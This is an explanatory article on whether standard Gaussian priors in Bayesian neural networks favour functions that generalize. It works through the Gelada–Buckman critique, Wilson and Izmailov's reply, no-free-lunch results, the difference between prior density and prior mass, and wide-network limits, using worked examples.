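# Do standard Bayesian neural network priors favour functions that generalize?

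## What is a prior over neural network functions, and why was it called into question?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture is the fixed plan for computing an output from an input and the weights: how many layers there are, which units connect to which, and what arithmetic each unit performs. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that makes the outputs match a set of labelled examples. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over all the settings and predicts by averaging over them.

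Bayesian neural networks are appealing because of how they treat uncertainty. Many different weight settings usually fit the same training examples but can disagree about other inputs. Uncertainty about which setting is correct is called epistemic uncertainty, to distinguish it from measurement noise. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) attributes the well-known overconfidence of ordinary classifiers to ignoring this uncertainty. Averaging predictions over many settings should reduce confidence where they disagree. How well this works depends partly on the probability assigned to each setting before seeing any data, and around the end of 2019 researchers began to debate whether the usual choice of these probabilities makes sense.

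### From weights to predictions

The calculation starts from a weight prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before anyone has looked at the data. Next comes the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives the labels in the training set D. For a classifier this is the product, over all training examples, of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Bayes' rule combines the two:

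p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It makes the posterior add up to one, and statisticians call it the marginal likelihood or the evidence. For a new input x, the predictive distribution over outputs y is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

so that each weight setting contributes its own prediction, in proportion to its posterior probability.

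A network's weights affect its predictions only through the function they compute, and many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. Drawing weights from the weight prior and running the network with them therefore gives a random function. The distribution of that function is the function prior, and P(f) is the total prior probability of all the weights that compute f. With finitely many inputs and labels, a function is a complete list of labels, one per input, and P(f) can be positive. With real-valued outputs, a single function typically has probability zero, so we have to consider sets of functions instead.

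A single unit shows how the architecture shapes the prior over functions. The unit has a weight w and an offset b, and outputs + when wx + b is positive and − otherwise. If the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, there are eight possible labellings. When w and b are independent standard Gaussians, all directions in the (w, b) plane are equally likely, so the probability of a labelling is the fraction of directions that produce it. This gives +++ and −−− probability 1/4 each, and the four labellings that switch sign once 1/8 each. The other two, +−+ and −+−, have probability zero because no straight line produces them. If the label at −1 is observed to be +, three labellings remain possible, +++ with posterior probability 1/2 and ++− and +−− with 1/4 each. The predictive probability of + therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4 at the neighbouring input 0, but stays at 1/2 at the far input 1. The prior's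 preference for constant labellings comes from how the architecture maps weights to functions, since the Gaussian itself favours no direction in the (w, b) plane.

### The priors in use

Most practitioners give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and a common standard deviation α, written N(0, α²I). The negative logarithm of this density is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2α², plus a constant. Finding the most probable weights under the posterior is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. A smaller α means a heavier penalty. In Wilson's view, training this way is still not Bayesian, because it settles on one weight setting instead of averaging over many, and the averaging is what makes the method Bayesian.

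Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, recommend choosing the scale α by cross-validation (performance on held-out data) or using a standard value for weight decay, which was 0.24 in their image experiments. Theorists who study very wide networks usually make the variance inversely proportional to the number of units in a layer, so that the sum arriving at each unit does not grow with the width.

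In orthodox Bayesian statistics, a prior is meant to state one's beliefs, and none of this looks much like that. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) found it common practice to fall back on a seemingly uninformative standard Gaussian, and called the trend troubling. One reason it gives is that, in many dimensions, a standard Gaussian puts nearly all its probability on a thin spherical shell around the origin. With a million weights, the shell's radius is about 1,000, and few people would claim to have believed in advance that the right weights lie there. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still counts the design of an appropriate prior among the obstacles to making BNNs work.

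One can also put a prior on functions directly, without going through the weights, usually with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely, and the kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. If a BNN has one hidden layer and its weights are independent, suitably scaled and of finite variance, its function prior converges to a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide.

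For a network of realistic size, with perhaps tens of millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Researchers approximate it in several ways:

- Variational inference picks a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, and adjusts it to lie as close to the posterior as possible.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one peak of the posterior.
- Sampling methods generate a long sequence of weight settings that, run for long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.
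- Deep ensembles train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions.

Many researchers describe deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival of the other methods. Wilson and Izmailov object that an ensemble estimates the same averaging integral, often better than methods that explore the region around a single solution, and the later post *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* urges researchers to drop the contrast. The quality of these approximations matters to any argument about priors, because a good prediction from an approximate BNN may have little to do with the exact posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* gives this worry some support, reporting that variational inference, the Laplace approximation and two other popular algorithms update inconsistently and forget old data when new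 data arrive in sequence.

### Networks that fit random labels

The dispute grew out of an experiment that did not use Bayesian methods. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained standard image classifiers without changing the training settings. The labels now had no relation to the pictures, so one might have expected training to stall.

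It did not. The table shows their results for four networks, all trained without explicit regularization, which means techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
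| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as that level increased. Weight decay did not usually prevent memorization, although the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when trained with it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n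 points in d dimensions.

According to classical learning theory, a model that can express only a few functions and fits the training data should also perform well on new data, because it is unlikely to have fit the training data by luck. These networks can express practically any labelling of the training set, so that argument gives no useful guarantee for them. A decade later, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) still treat their good performance as a puzzle in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that the popular answer, a built-in preference for simple functions, lacks a theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. They also use an older distinction between a restriction bias, which limits the functions a learner can return, and a preference bias, which ranks the functions within its reach.

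The random-label results imply that generalization depends mostly on a preference among functions that fit the training data. This preference could come from the architecture and the prior, or from the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues suspected that stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for adjusting weights, supplied some of it. The source matters a good deal for a BNN because Bayes' rule does not use gradient descent. If the training algorithm supplied the whole preference, an exact posterior would lose it.

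### The dispute

Carles Gelada opened the argument with a claim on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University answered at length, and in January 2020 posted the self-contained note already mentioned. About a month after the tweets, Gelada and Buckman, in *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave the criticism a fuller form, since they felt that most of the replies had missed its point. (A banner on the original post describes a later version as having the same content.)

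In their post, Gelada and Buckman say they agree with the Bayesian approach in general but object to the priors. They distinguish two distributions over functions. The true distribution is how often each classification task occurs in the world, which nobody knows. The other, q, is the prior that the builder of a BNN chooses. Some defenders of BNNs argued that an uninformative q is sound when the true distribution is unknown. Others argued that the architecture turns a generic prior over weights into a good prior over functions. Gelada and Buckman reject the first defence and doubt the second.

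Gelada and Buckman's definition of a generalization-agnostic prior builds on the random-label experiment. If a training set D with correct labels is enlarged with further inputs that carry wrong labels, some setting of the weights fits the whole enlarged set. The function h computed with these weights and the correct function g both fit D perfectly, but h is wrong on the added inputs. A prior q is generalization-agnostic if q(g) ≈ q(h), that is, if it gives similar probability to functions that generalize well and to functions like h that generalize badly. Gelada and Buckman argue that, under such a prior, the data in D are not enough to choose between g and h.

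That claim is conditional, and whether real priors meet the condition is a separate question. Gelada and Buckman thought they probably do, arguing informally that a Gaussian density is smooth and that training moves the weights only a short way, but they labelled this part of the post "pure speculation" and asked readers for any work that had tested it. They also conceded that BNNs generalize in practice and give seemingly reasonable uncertainty estimates. They suggested that the approximations might be responsible, and that the exact posterior might be useless if anyone could compute it. Until this was settled, they argued, anyone who claims good uncertainty estimates from a BNN is in effect claiming a good prior, and should have to answer the question "what evidence are you providing that your priors are any good?"

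Wilson agrees in his note that the prior over functions is the one that matters. He writes that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because its samples would be white noise. But a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, gives functions a great deal of structure through the architecture. Wilson replies that a network's ability to fit random labels shows only which functions it can represent. He expects the mass of good solutions to exceed the mass of bad ones on the problems to which people usually apply neural networks. At this point in the exchange, that too was an expectation, based on indirect evidence, chiefly that the same architectures do well under ordinary training.

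Wilson and Izmailov based the reply on two concepts, support and inductive biases. A model's support is the range of datasets to which it gives a marginal likelihood above zero, meaning every dataset it could have produced. Its inductive biases are the relative probabilities of those datasets. In the one-unit example above, the support contains six of the eight labellings, and the inductive bias is that each constant labelling is twice as probable as each labelling with one switch. A straight-line model has narrow support and will converge to a wrong answer if the truth is curved. A model with wide support can represent the truth, but it will not converge to it efficiently if it spreads its probability too evenly. Wilson and Izmailov want wide support that includes noise, with most of the probability on datasets from the kind of problem at hand.

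They also show that models other than neural networks can fit noise. A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The same model reached 54.3% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. The functions most likely under its prior are smooth and simple, but the model can still fit pure noise.

The random-label experiment proves that a network can represent badly generalizing functions such as h, but Zhang and colleagues found their networks by gradient descent and did not measure how much prior probability such functions have. The experiment therefore cannot show that a prior is generalization-agnostic. It cannot show the opposite either, and Wilson and Izmailov do not claim that the standard prior is ideal. When discussing why BNN posteriors may need adjusting, they grant that the prior probably places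 much more mass than one would want on solutions outside the datasets people typically consider.

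## When does a prior leave predictions on unseen inputs uncertain?

Gelada and Buckman's argument about generalization-agnostic priors takes two lines of algebra. Suppose that there are finitely many inputs and labels, and that every training label is correct. A function then has likelihood 1 if it matches every label in the training set D, and 0 if it misses even one. For a function f that fits D, Bayes' rule reduces to

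q(f | D) = q(f) / q(D)

where the marginal likelihood q(D) is now simply the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing this equation for the correct function g by the same equation for a bad function h that also fits gives

q(g | D) / q(h | D) = q(g) / q(h)

The data D are equally likely under g and h, so if the two functions were equally probable before training, they are equally probable afterwards, however many examples D contains. Since h is wrong at some unseen input x, Gelada and Buckman conclude that no amount of data can reduce the uncertainty about the right output there.

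The equation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A BNN does not have to choose between g and h. Its prediction at x adds up the posterior probabilities of all the functions that fit, and functions that differ elsewhere can agree at x. Let R(x) be the total prior mass of the functions that fit D and give the right label at x, and let W(x) be the mass of those that fit D and give a wrong one. The BNN's probability for the right label is then

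R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

The sum R(x) includes the term q(g), and the sum W(x) includes the term q(h). Even if we know these two terms are equal, we know very little about the sums.

### Two ways the comparison misleads

Suppose a prior gives equal probability to 100 functions on the integers from 0 to 100. Function t, with t running from 1 to 100, labels every input below t as + and every other input as −. The truth is function 50, and the training set contains only the label + at input 0 and the label − at input 100. All 100 functions fit this data, so function 100 is as probable as the truth, even though it generalizes badly and is wrong on 50 of the 99 unseen inputs. At input 1, however, 99 of the 100 functions give the right label, so the BNN predicts that label with 99% certainty.

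More data also help in this example. At input 30, the right label starts with a probability of 70%. Observing the labels at 25 and 75 leaves functions 26 to 75, of which 45 out of 50 are right at input 30, so the probability rises to 90%. Every function that still fits the data remains exactly as probable as the true function. The BNN learns even though its prior gives equal probability to a good function and a bad one, as the definition of a generalization-agnostic prior requires.

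A prior can also favour the true function over each alternative and still lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose 1,000 other functions fit the data but give the wrong label at x, and the true function is the only one that fits the data and gives the right label there. If the prior makes the true function 10 times as probable as each of the others, the right label gets a probability of 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. With only two labels, the BNN assigns about 99% probability to the wrong one.

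There are usually many bad functions. If there are two labels and every labelling is possible, each additional unseen input doubles the number of functions that fit, so 20 unseen inputs give 1,048,576 of them. If a prior favours only the truth and treats all the other functions alike, it must make the truth about four million times as probable as each of the others to give the right label at x a probability of 90%. A prior can reach 90% much more easily by favouring a whole family of functions that agree with the truth at most inputs, as the 100-function prior does near the ends of its range.

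### A prior that cannot learn

A uniform prior over all possible binary labellings leaves every unseen input at 50%, however many other labels are known. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, four labellings still fit, and each untried kind is tasty in two of them. After a seventh kind, two labellings are left, and they disagree about the eighth. In general, if n of N inputs have known labels, 2^(N−n) labellings fit, and half of them are right at any given unseen input.

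With more than two labels, the expected error is higher. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the expected error of any learning algorithm under a uniform prior as (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. For ten classes that is 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the idea behind this result at least to George Boole, who pointed out in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws do not affect what to expect from future ones.

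Learning can fail even when the prior is not exactly uniform. With two labels, flipping the label that a function fitting D gives to an unseen input x produces another function that fits D, because x is not in D. Among the functions that fit D, those that are right at x therefore pair one to one with those that are wrong at x. If the prior probabilities within each pair differ by at most a factor of c, then R(x) is at most c times W(x), and the right label has probability at most c/(1 + c). For c = 2, this limit is two thirds, whatever the size of D.

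This gives a version of Gelada and Buckman's claim that does hold. It requires every function that fits the data to have nearly the same prior probability as its copy with one label changed, which is a far stronger condition than g and a single h having nearly the same prior probability. The 100-function prior does not meet it, because flipping one label in the middle of a run of pluses produces a function with prior probability zero.

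### The condition, and what more data do to it

A BNN gives the right label at x a probability of at least 1 − ε exactly when

W(x) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × R(x)

For 99% certainty at x, W(x), the prior mass of the functions that fit the training set but are wrong at x, must be at most 1/99 of R(x), the mass of those that fit and are right at x. R(x) and W(x) are the marginal likelihoods of the training set with x added under its right label or a wrong one, respectively. In the 100-function example, the condition holds at input 1 but fails at input 50, where the two masses are equal. To judge the prior as a whole, one can average W(x)/(R(x) + W(x)) over the inputs on which the network will be used. This average is the expected error rate of a single function drawn from the posterior, and it must fall towards zero as D grows for the BNN to learn.

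Both masses shrink as labels come in, because each new label eliminates the functions that disagree with it. R(x) can never fall below q(g), since correct labels never eliminate the true function g, but they can eliminate any particular bad function h. If h is wrong on 10% of inputs, it fits 100 randomly chosen examples with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. So the claim that uncertainty persists "no matter how big the dataset D is" cannot rest on one h. For uncertainty to persist as D grows, the prior has to keep giving enough mass to other bad functions that fit the larger D and are wrong somewhere else.

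If the true function g has prior probability q(g) above zero, predictions on unseen inputs cannot stay uncertain forever. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/q(g) functions can be at least as probable as g. With clean labels and inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the posterior's average error eventually goes to zero. But 1/q(g) may be astronomically large. Under the uniform prior on N inputs it is 2^N, which leaves enough bad functions to keep the prediction for every unseen input at 50% until its label arrives. The practical question is therefore how much data it takes to make the total probability of wrong functions small, and sample-size bounds based on prior mass address this question. When outputs are real numbers and every single function has probability zero, the prior mass of functions close to g replaces q(g).

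### Noisy labels

The cancellation in the posterior odds depends on the labels being correct. Suppose instead that there are two labels and each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A function that disagrees with k of the n training labels then has likelihood η^k (1 − η)^(n−k), and the odds become

q(g | D) / q(h | D) = q(g) / q(h) × ((1 − η)/η)^(k_h − k_g)

where k_g and k_h count the disagreements of g and h. The data now change the odds unless the two counts are equal, and the change can go in the wrong direction. With 10% noise and 100 examples, the truth disagrees with about 10 of the labels. A function h that has memorized every label, including the wrong ones, disagrees with none. The likelihood therefore favours h by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and a prior that gives g and h equal probability no longer leaves them tied. A useful prior has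 to give functions near the truth billions of times more mass than functions that happen to reproduce the noise.

With noise, the data also rule out bad functions gradually. In this example, each label a bad function disagrees with reduces its weight by a factor of 9, whereas without noise a single disagreement would reduce it to zero. Under the uniform prior over labellings, predictions at unseen inputs stay at 50% with or without noise.

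Classifiers complicate the argument even when their labels are clean. Two networks that classify every training image correctly can have very different likelihoods, because one may be more confident than the other. If one gives the correct class a probability of 99% on each of 100 images and the other gives it 90%, the first network's likelihood is about 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times the second's. g and h tie exactly only if they output labels without probabilities.

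### No free lunch

The oatmeal calculation is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. If error is the fraction of wrong labels and every possible target function counts equally, all algorithms have the same average error. With two untried kinds of oatmeal, any prediction gets both labels right for one of the four remaining labellings, one label right for two of them, and neither right for the last. The result holds even for anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that does worst on held-out data.

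Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against reading the theorems as advice to believe that targets are uniformly distributed. He derives them from a more general formula that does not make this assumption. In that formula, performance depends on how well the learner's distribution over functions after seeing the data aligns with the distribution of actual targets given the same data. For a BNN, the first distribution is q(f | D). The second comes from what Gelada and Buckman call the true distribution of tasks, which the builder does not control.

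No prior is good for every target. Suppose a BNN assigns 99% probability to the right label at every unseen input for some target g. If we reverse g's labels at all the unseen inputs and leave the training data D unchanged, the BNN makes the same predictions, but the right label now gets 1%. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe the same symmetry, in which every distribution where a classifier does well has an "inverse" distribution where it does badly.

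Whether a function generalizes also depends on the distribution of test inputs. In the 100-function example, function 100 disagrees with the target only on inputs 50 to 99. It therefore makes no mistakes if all the test inputs come from 1 to 49, but is wrong on every one if they all come from 50 to 99.

Someone who uses a standard prior could object that real tasks are plainly not uniformly distributed. Wolpert answers that the symmetry also holds among all possible priors over targets, with as many favouring one algorithm as the other. He therefore puts the burden on the user to show that the true prior suits the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden lies with Wolpert, because giving every target equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and he has not justified that assumption. They accept the weaker claim that every learner that works from data alone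 does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

The weaker statement is enough to show that whether a BNN prior favours functions that generalize depends on the class of targets and inputs, so anyone who defends such a prior has to name the class. Wilson and Izmailov limit their claim to particular classes of problems, such as images.

### Is "large volume" an explanation?

The volume hypothesis holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume. With clean labels, and with volume measured by the weight prior, this nearly restates the condition on R(x) and W(x). Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that as a fundamental explanation volume is "either tautological or ill-defined". The hypothesis is ill-defined until someone specifies the target and the inputs used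 for evaluation, because whether a function generalizes depends on both and a training set alone does not determine them. Once they are specified, saying that a random network that fits will probably generalize because most such networks do nearly repeats the observation.

The objection applies to volume as an explanation, but one can still measure volume. The test has to fix the target and the test inputs independently of the prior, then measure how the volume is distributed. Pakman and colleagues do this with networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. They estimate how many networks reach each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. If the prior weights all the networks equally, the average test accuracy among those that fit every training example equals R(x)/(R(x) + W(x)) averaged over the test inputs. Such a test could show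 that the prior does not favour generalization, because most of the networks that fit might do no better than chance on the test inputs.

An explanation also needs a property of the prior that one can define without mentioning the target. Pakman and colleagues propose simplicity bias and regard large volume as one of its consequences. The argument is then no longer circular, because whether real targets are simple in the relevant sense is a separate empirical question.

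### Accuracy, concentration and calibration

The dispute over BNN priors conflates three demands, of which accuracy is the easiest to meet. With two labels, the BNN's most probable label at x is right whenever R(x) exceeds W(x), even slightly. With more labels, R(x) only has to exceed the mass on each wrong label separately.

Concentration requires the posterior to put most of its probability on the truth, or on functions that are nearly identical to it. Accurate predictions do not depend on this, as the earlier examples show:

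| Prior and input | Posterior probability of the true function | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equally probable functions, input 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 equally probable functions, input 50 | 1% | 50% |
| Truth favoured 10 to 1 over each of 1,000 bad functions | 1% | 1% |
| All labellings equally probable, six of eight inputs seen | 25% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the true function has a posterior probability of 1%, but the probability of the right label ranges from 99% down to 1%. The true function's posterior probability is highest under the uniform prior, yet the prediction there is no better than a coin toss. Wilson and Izmailov likewise treat an accurate predictive distribution as the goal of approximate inference, and this goal does not require representing the whole posterior accurately. They expect the posterior to collapse onto a single hypothesis as data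 accumulate, but a BNN can predict well long before then.

A BNN is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the labels to which it gives 70% are correct. A calibrated BNN can still be useless. If every labelling really is equally likely, the uniform prior's 50% is perfectly calibrated, and no learner could do better. Always saying 50% even gives a lower squared error than guessing with full confidence, at 0.25 per label instead of an average of 0.5. This is consistent with Wolpert's finding that algorithms are equal when measured by the fraction of wrong labels, but not when measured by squared error.

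A BNN can also be accurate but badly calibrated. When function 50 is the truth in the 100-function example, the BNN labels all 98 unseen inputs correctly, excluding the tie at input 50. Its average confidence on them is only 75%, so it is underconfident. If the truth is function 100, the same training data lead to the same predictions, but only 49 of the 98 are right, so the BNN is overconfident. Averaged over all 100 possible truths, confidence equals accuracy, but this is guaranteed only if tasks occur as often as the prior assumes. A mismatch between q and the true distribution of tasks can therefore make the uncertainty estimates wrong even when the most probable labels are right.

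## Does a smooth prior over weights mean a flat prior over functions?

Gelada and Buckman base their suspicion of Gaussian priors on the prior density at individual weight settings, but a BNN's prediction at an unseen input depends on the prior mass of whole sets of functions. They note that a Gaussian density is smooth, so it takes similar values at neighbouring points, and that training on any dataset, with correct or corrupted labels, almost always moves the weights only a tiny distance from their random starting values. The weights that training finds for the correct function g and for the bad function h should then both lie close to the start, where the density is about the same. They argue that the prior therefore probably does not distinguish g from h.

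Two networks with nearby weights can label the same image differently. If the last hidden layer has 10,000 units that each output +1 or −1 for an image, the network might multiply these outputs by 10,000 weights, add them up and divide by 100. Moving every weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the result then raises it by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1, which can easily change the predicted class. Yet the weight vector has moved a distance of only 1, while a typical draw of 10,000 standard Gaussian weights lies about 100 from the origin. The opposite move lowers the result by 1, so opposite labels are equally close to the starting weights. Either move usually changes the prior density by a factor of less than five.

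The density changes more over longer steps. With a million weights, 1% of the typical distance from the origin is 10, and a step of that length in a random direction lowers the density by a factor of around e⁵⁰. Gelada and Buckman do not say how small "tiny" is. But even if the two weight settings have exactly the same density, the conclusion about functions does not follow.

### Density at a point and total probability

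As an integral, the prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ p(w) dw, taken over every w for which the network computes f

A function's prior probability is the integral of the density p(w) over all the weight settings that produce it, so it depends on the volume those settings occupy as well as the density at each one. This is why the single unit with weight w and offset b favours constant labellings, even though all points at the same distance from the origin have the same density.

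In high dimensions the gap can be enormous. Take a network with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian weights. Suppose it computes function A whenever 10 particular weights have given signs, and function B whenever 100 particular weights have given signs, with at least one weight on which the two requirements conflict. Each sign is right with probability 1/2, which gives the following:

| | Function A | Function B |
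|---|---|---|
| Weights with a required sign | 10 | 100 |
| Prior probability | 2⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Typical distance of its weights from the origin | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Typical distance from a random start to its nearest weights | 2.2 | 7.1 |

A is 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, times as probable as B. The Gaussian density depends only on the weights' distance from the origin, which their signs do not affect, so typical weights for A and for B have the same density. A is more probable because more choices of sign compute it. If the absolute values of all 1,000 weights are fixed, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the signs, all with equal density, of which 2⁹⁹⁰ compute A and 2⁹⁰⁰ compute B.

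Both of Gelada and Buckman's facts roughly hold here. The density is smooth, and the nearest weights for either function are fairly close to a random start. At those nearest points, the density is about six billion times higher for B than for A. This is because reaching B means moving about 50 weights with the wrong sign back to zero, which shortens the weight vector more than correcting the five or so that must change to reach A. Ranking the two functions by the density where training ended would therefore put them in the wrong order.

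A density also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Storing a positive weight w as its cube changes the ratio between the densities at w = 1 and w = 2 by a factor of 4, but leaves the probability of each function unchanged.

This large difference in mass between A and B does not determine what a BNN would predict, because 2⁹⁰ different functions like B would together have as much mass as A. There can be that many, since 100 weights have 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns.

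### Posterior mass

Wilson and Izmailov make this reply in general terms, writing that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning". They accept that weights with a high posterior density can generalize badly, but they expect the weights that generalize well to have the most posterior mass, and therefore to contribute the most to a BNN's averaged predictions.

Their reason involves flat regions, where the training loss stays low as the weights vary. Earlier work had associated flat regions with good generalization, and in many dimensions a slightly wider region has far more volume. A region that is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. One objection is that rescaling the weights can produce flat solutions that generalize badly. Wilson and Izmailov answer that all the weight settings in such a region compute nearly the same function, so they are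 redundant in the Bayesian model average. This only partly meets the objection, because the region's entire mass still counts toward that function's probability.

The distinction between density and mass shows that similar densities do not imply similar probabilities, but it does not show that real priors favour good functions. In the example, A could be the wrong function, and the prior would still favour it by a factor of 10²⁷. Testing Wilson's expectation that good solutions outweigh bad ones requires measuring the volumes of trained networks or finding out which functions get the mass.

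### When the posterior over weights looks like the prior

Gelada and Buckman's intuition does get one thing right, which is that individual weights may hardly change when a network learns. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show this with a very simple network. It has one input x, M hidden units without any nonlinearity, and one output:

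f(x) = (w₁,₁w₂,₁ + … + w₁,ₘw₂,ₘ + … + w₁,ᴍw₂,ᴍ) x

Here w₁,ₘ is the weight into unit m and w₂,ₘ is the weight out of it. The network has 2M weights, but it can compute only straight lines through the origin, and the sum in brackets is the slope β. Many changes to the weights don't affect β, such as flipping both signs in a pair, reordering the pairs, doubling one weight and halving its partner, or rotating the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights together. An independent Gaussian prior with variance τ² has the same density before and after each of these changes except doubling and halving, where the density is higher when the two weights are closer in magnitude.

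If the data determine the slope exactly, each weight still has mean zero because of the sign flips. The M products are interchangeable and must add up to β, so each averages β/M, which is also the covariance between the two weights in a pair. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance τ². When M is 1, a plot of the two weights looks like a butterfly, because their product must stay close to β. With larger M, the plot for any one pair becomes a round cloud centred on zero, much like the prior.

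Data can determine the function while barely changing the distribution of any single weight. With M = 10,000 and τ = 1, the slope has a prior standard deviation of 100. If the data fix the slope at 100, no uncertainty about the function remains. Yet each weight still has mean zero and a variance of almost exactly 1, and the correlation within each pair is only 0.01. Summed over 10,000 pairs, these small correlations produce the slope of 100.

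The same network shows how probability density differs from probability mass. Among the weight settings that give a slope of 100, those with the highest prior density have a squared length of 200, and weight decay would pull training towards them. Typical posterior samples have a squared length of about 20,000. Prior density is higher at the shorter settings by a factor of e⁹⁹⁰⁰, but there are so few of them that they contribute practically nothing to the BNN's average.

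Kobialka and colleagues looked for this resemblance between individual weights and the prior, which they call "prior conformity", in nonlinear networks. They drew far more posterior samples than earlier studies had, including 10 million from 10,000 independent sampler runs for one network with four hidden layers. The posterior distributions of weights in the middle layers closely matched their Gaussian prior, but those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much narrower than the prior.

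The paper explains the match by directions in which the weights can move without affecting the fit. With n single-output training examples and d weights, at least d − n independent directions leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples has at least 950,000 such directions. In a local Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the variance along these directions equals the prior variance. The argument is only local, and most of the paper's theory concerns fully connected networks.

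A single weight's posterior distribution resembles the prior because it averages over all the other weights, so the resemblance doesn't mean that the posterior has ignored the data. Kobialka and colleagues computed the correlations between weights in two networks of different sizes and found an intricate structure in both. They contrast this with variational approximations, which earlier work had found can disregard the data in wide networks.

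### The infinite-width limit

As a network with one hidden layer gets wider, its function prior approaches a Gaussian process. This happens because the output is a sum of independent random contributions, one from each hidden unit, and the central limit theorem makes such a sum approximately Gaussian when there are many units. The kernel's value at two inputs is determined by the product of a hidden unit's outputs at those inputs, averaged over random hidden units. Theorists have extended the result to deep, convolutional and attention networks.

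This limiting prior is generally far from flat over functions. If the outputs at two inputs have equal variance and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.9 that is about 86%. A uniform prior over labellings would make it 50% for every pair of inputs, so even very similar inputs would need uncorrelated outputs.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that if the function prior converges to a Gaussian process, the exact BNN posterior over functions converges to that process's posterior. The proof requires the likelihood to be a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs. Gaussian noise and the usual class probabilities meet this condition, but the all-or-nothing likelihood for noiseless labels is not continuous, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

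Hron and colleagues checked the result on a small dataset with rejection sampling, which draws weights from the prior and keeps each draw with a probability proportional to its likelihood, so the kept draws are exact posterior samples. Of two million draws at each width, they kept 3,187 for a network with one unit per hidden layer and 8,596 for one with 1,000. As the width increased, the BNN's predictions became indistinguishable from those of the Gaussian process.

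A second result in the same paper seems to contradict the first. When the network is scaled so that every weight has a prior variance of 1, the posterior over any fixed, finite set of weights converges to the prior as the network widens, except for the output-layer biases. Hron and colleagues warn that little can be concluded from this about finite networks, because the result does not describe all the weights jointly.

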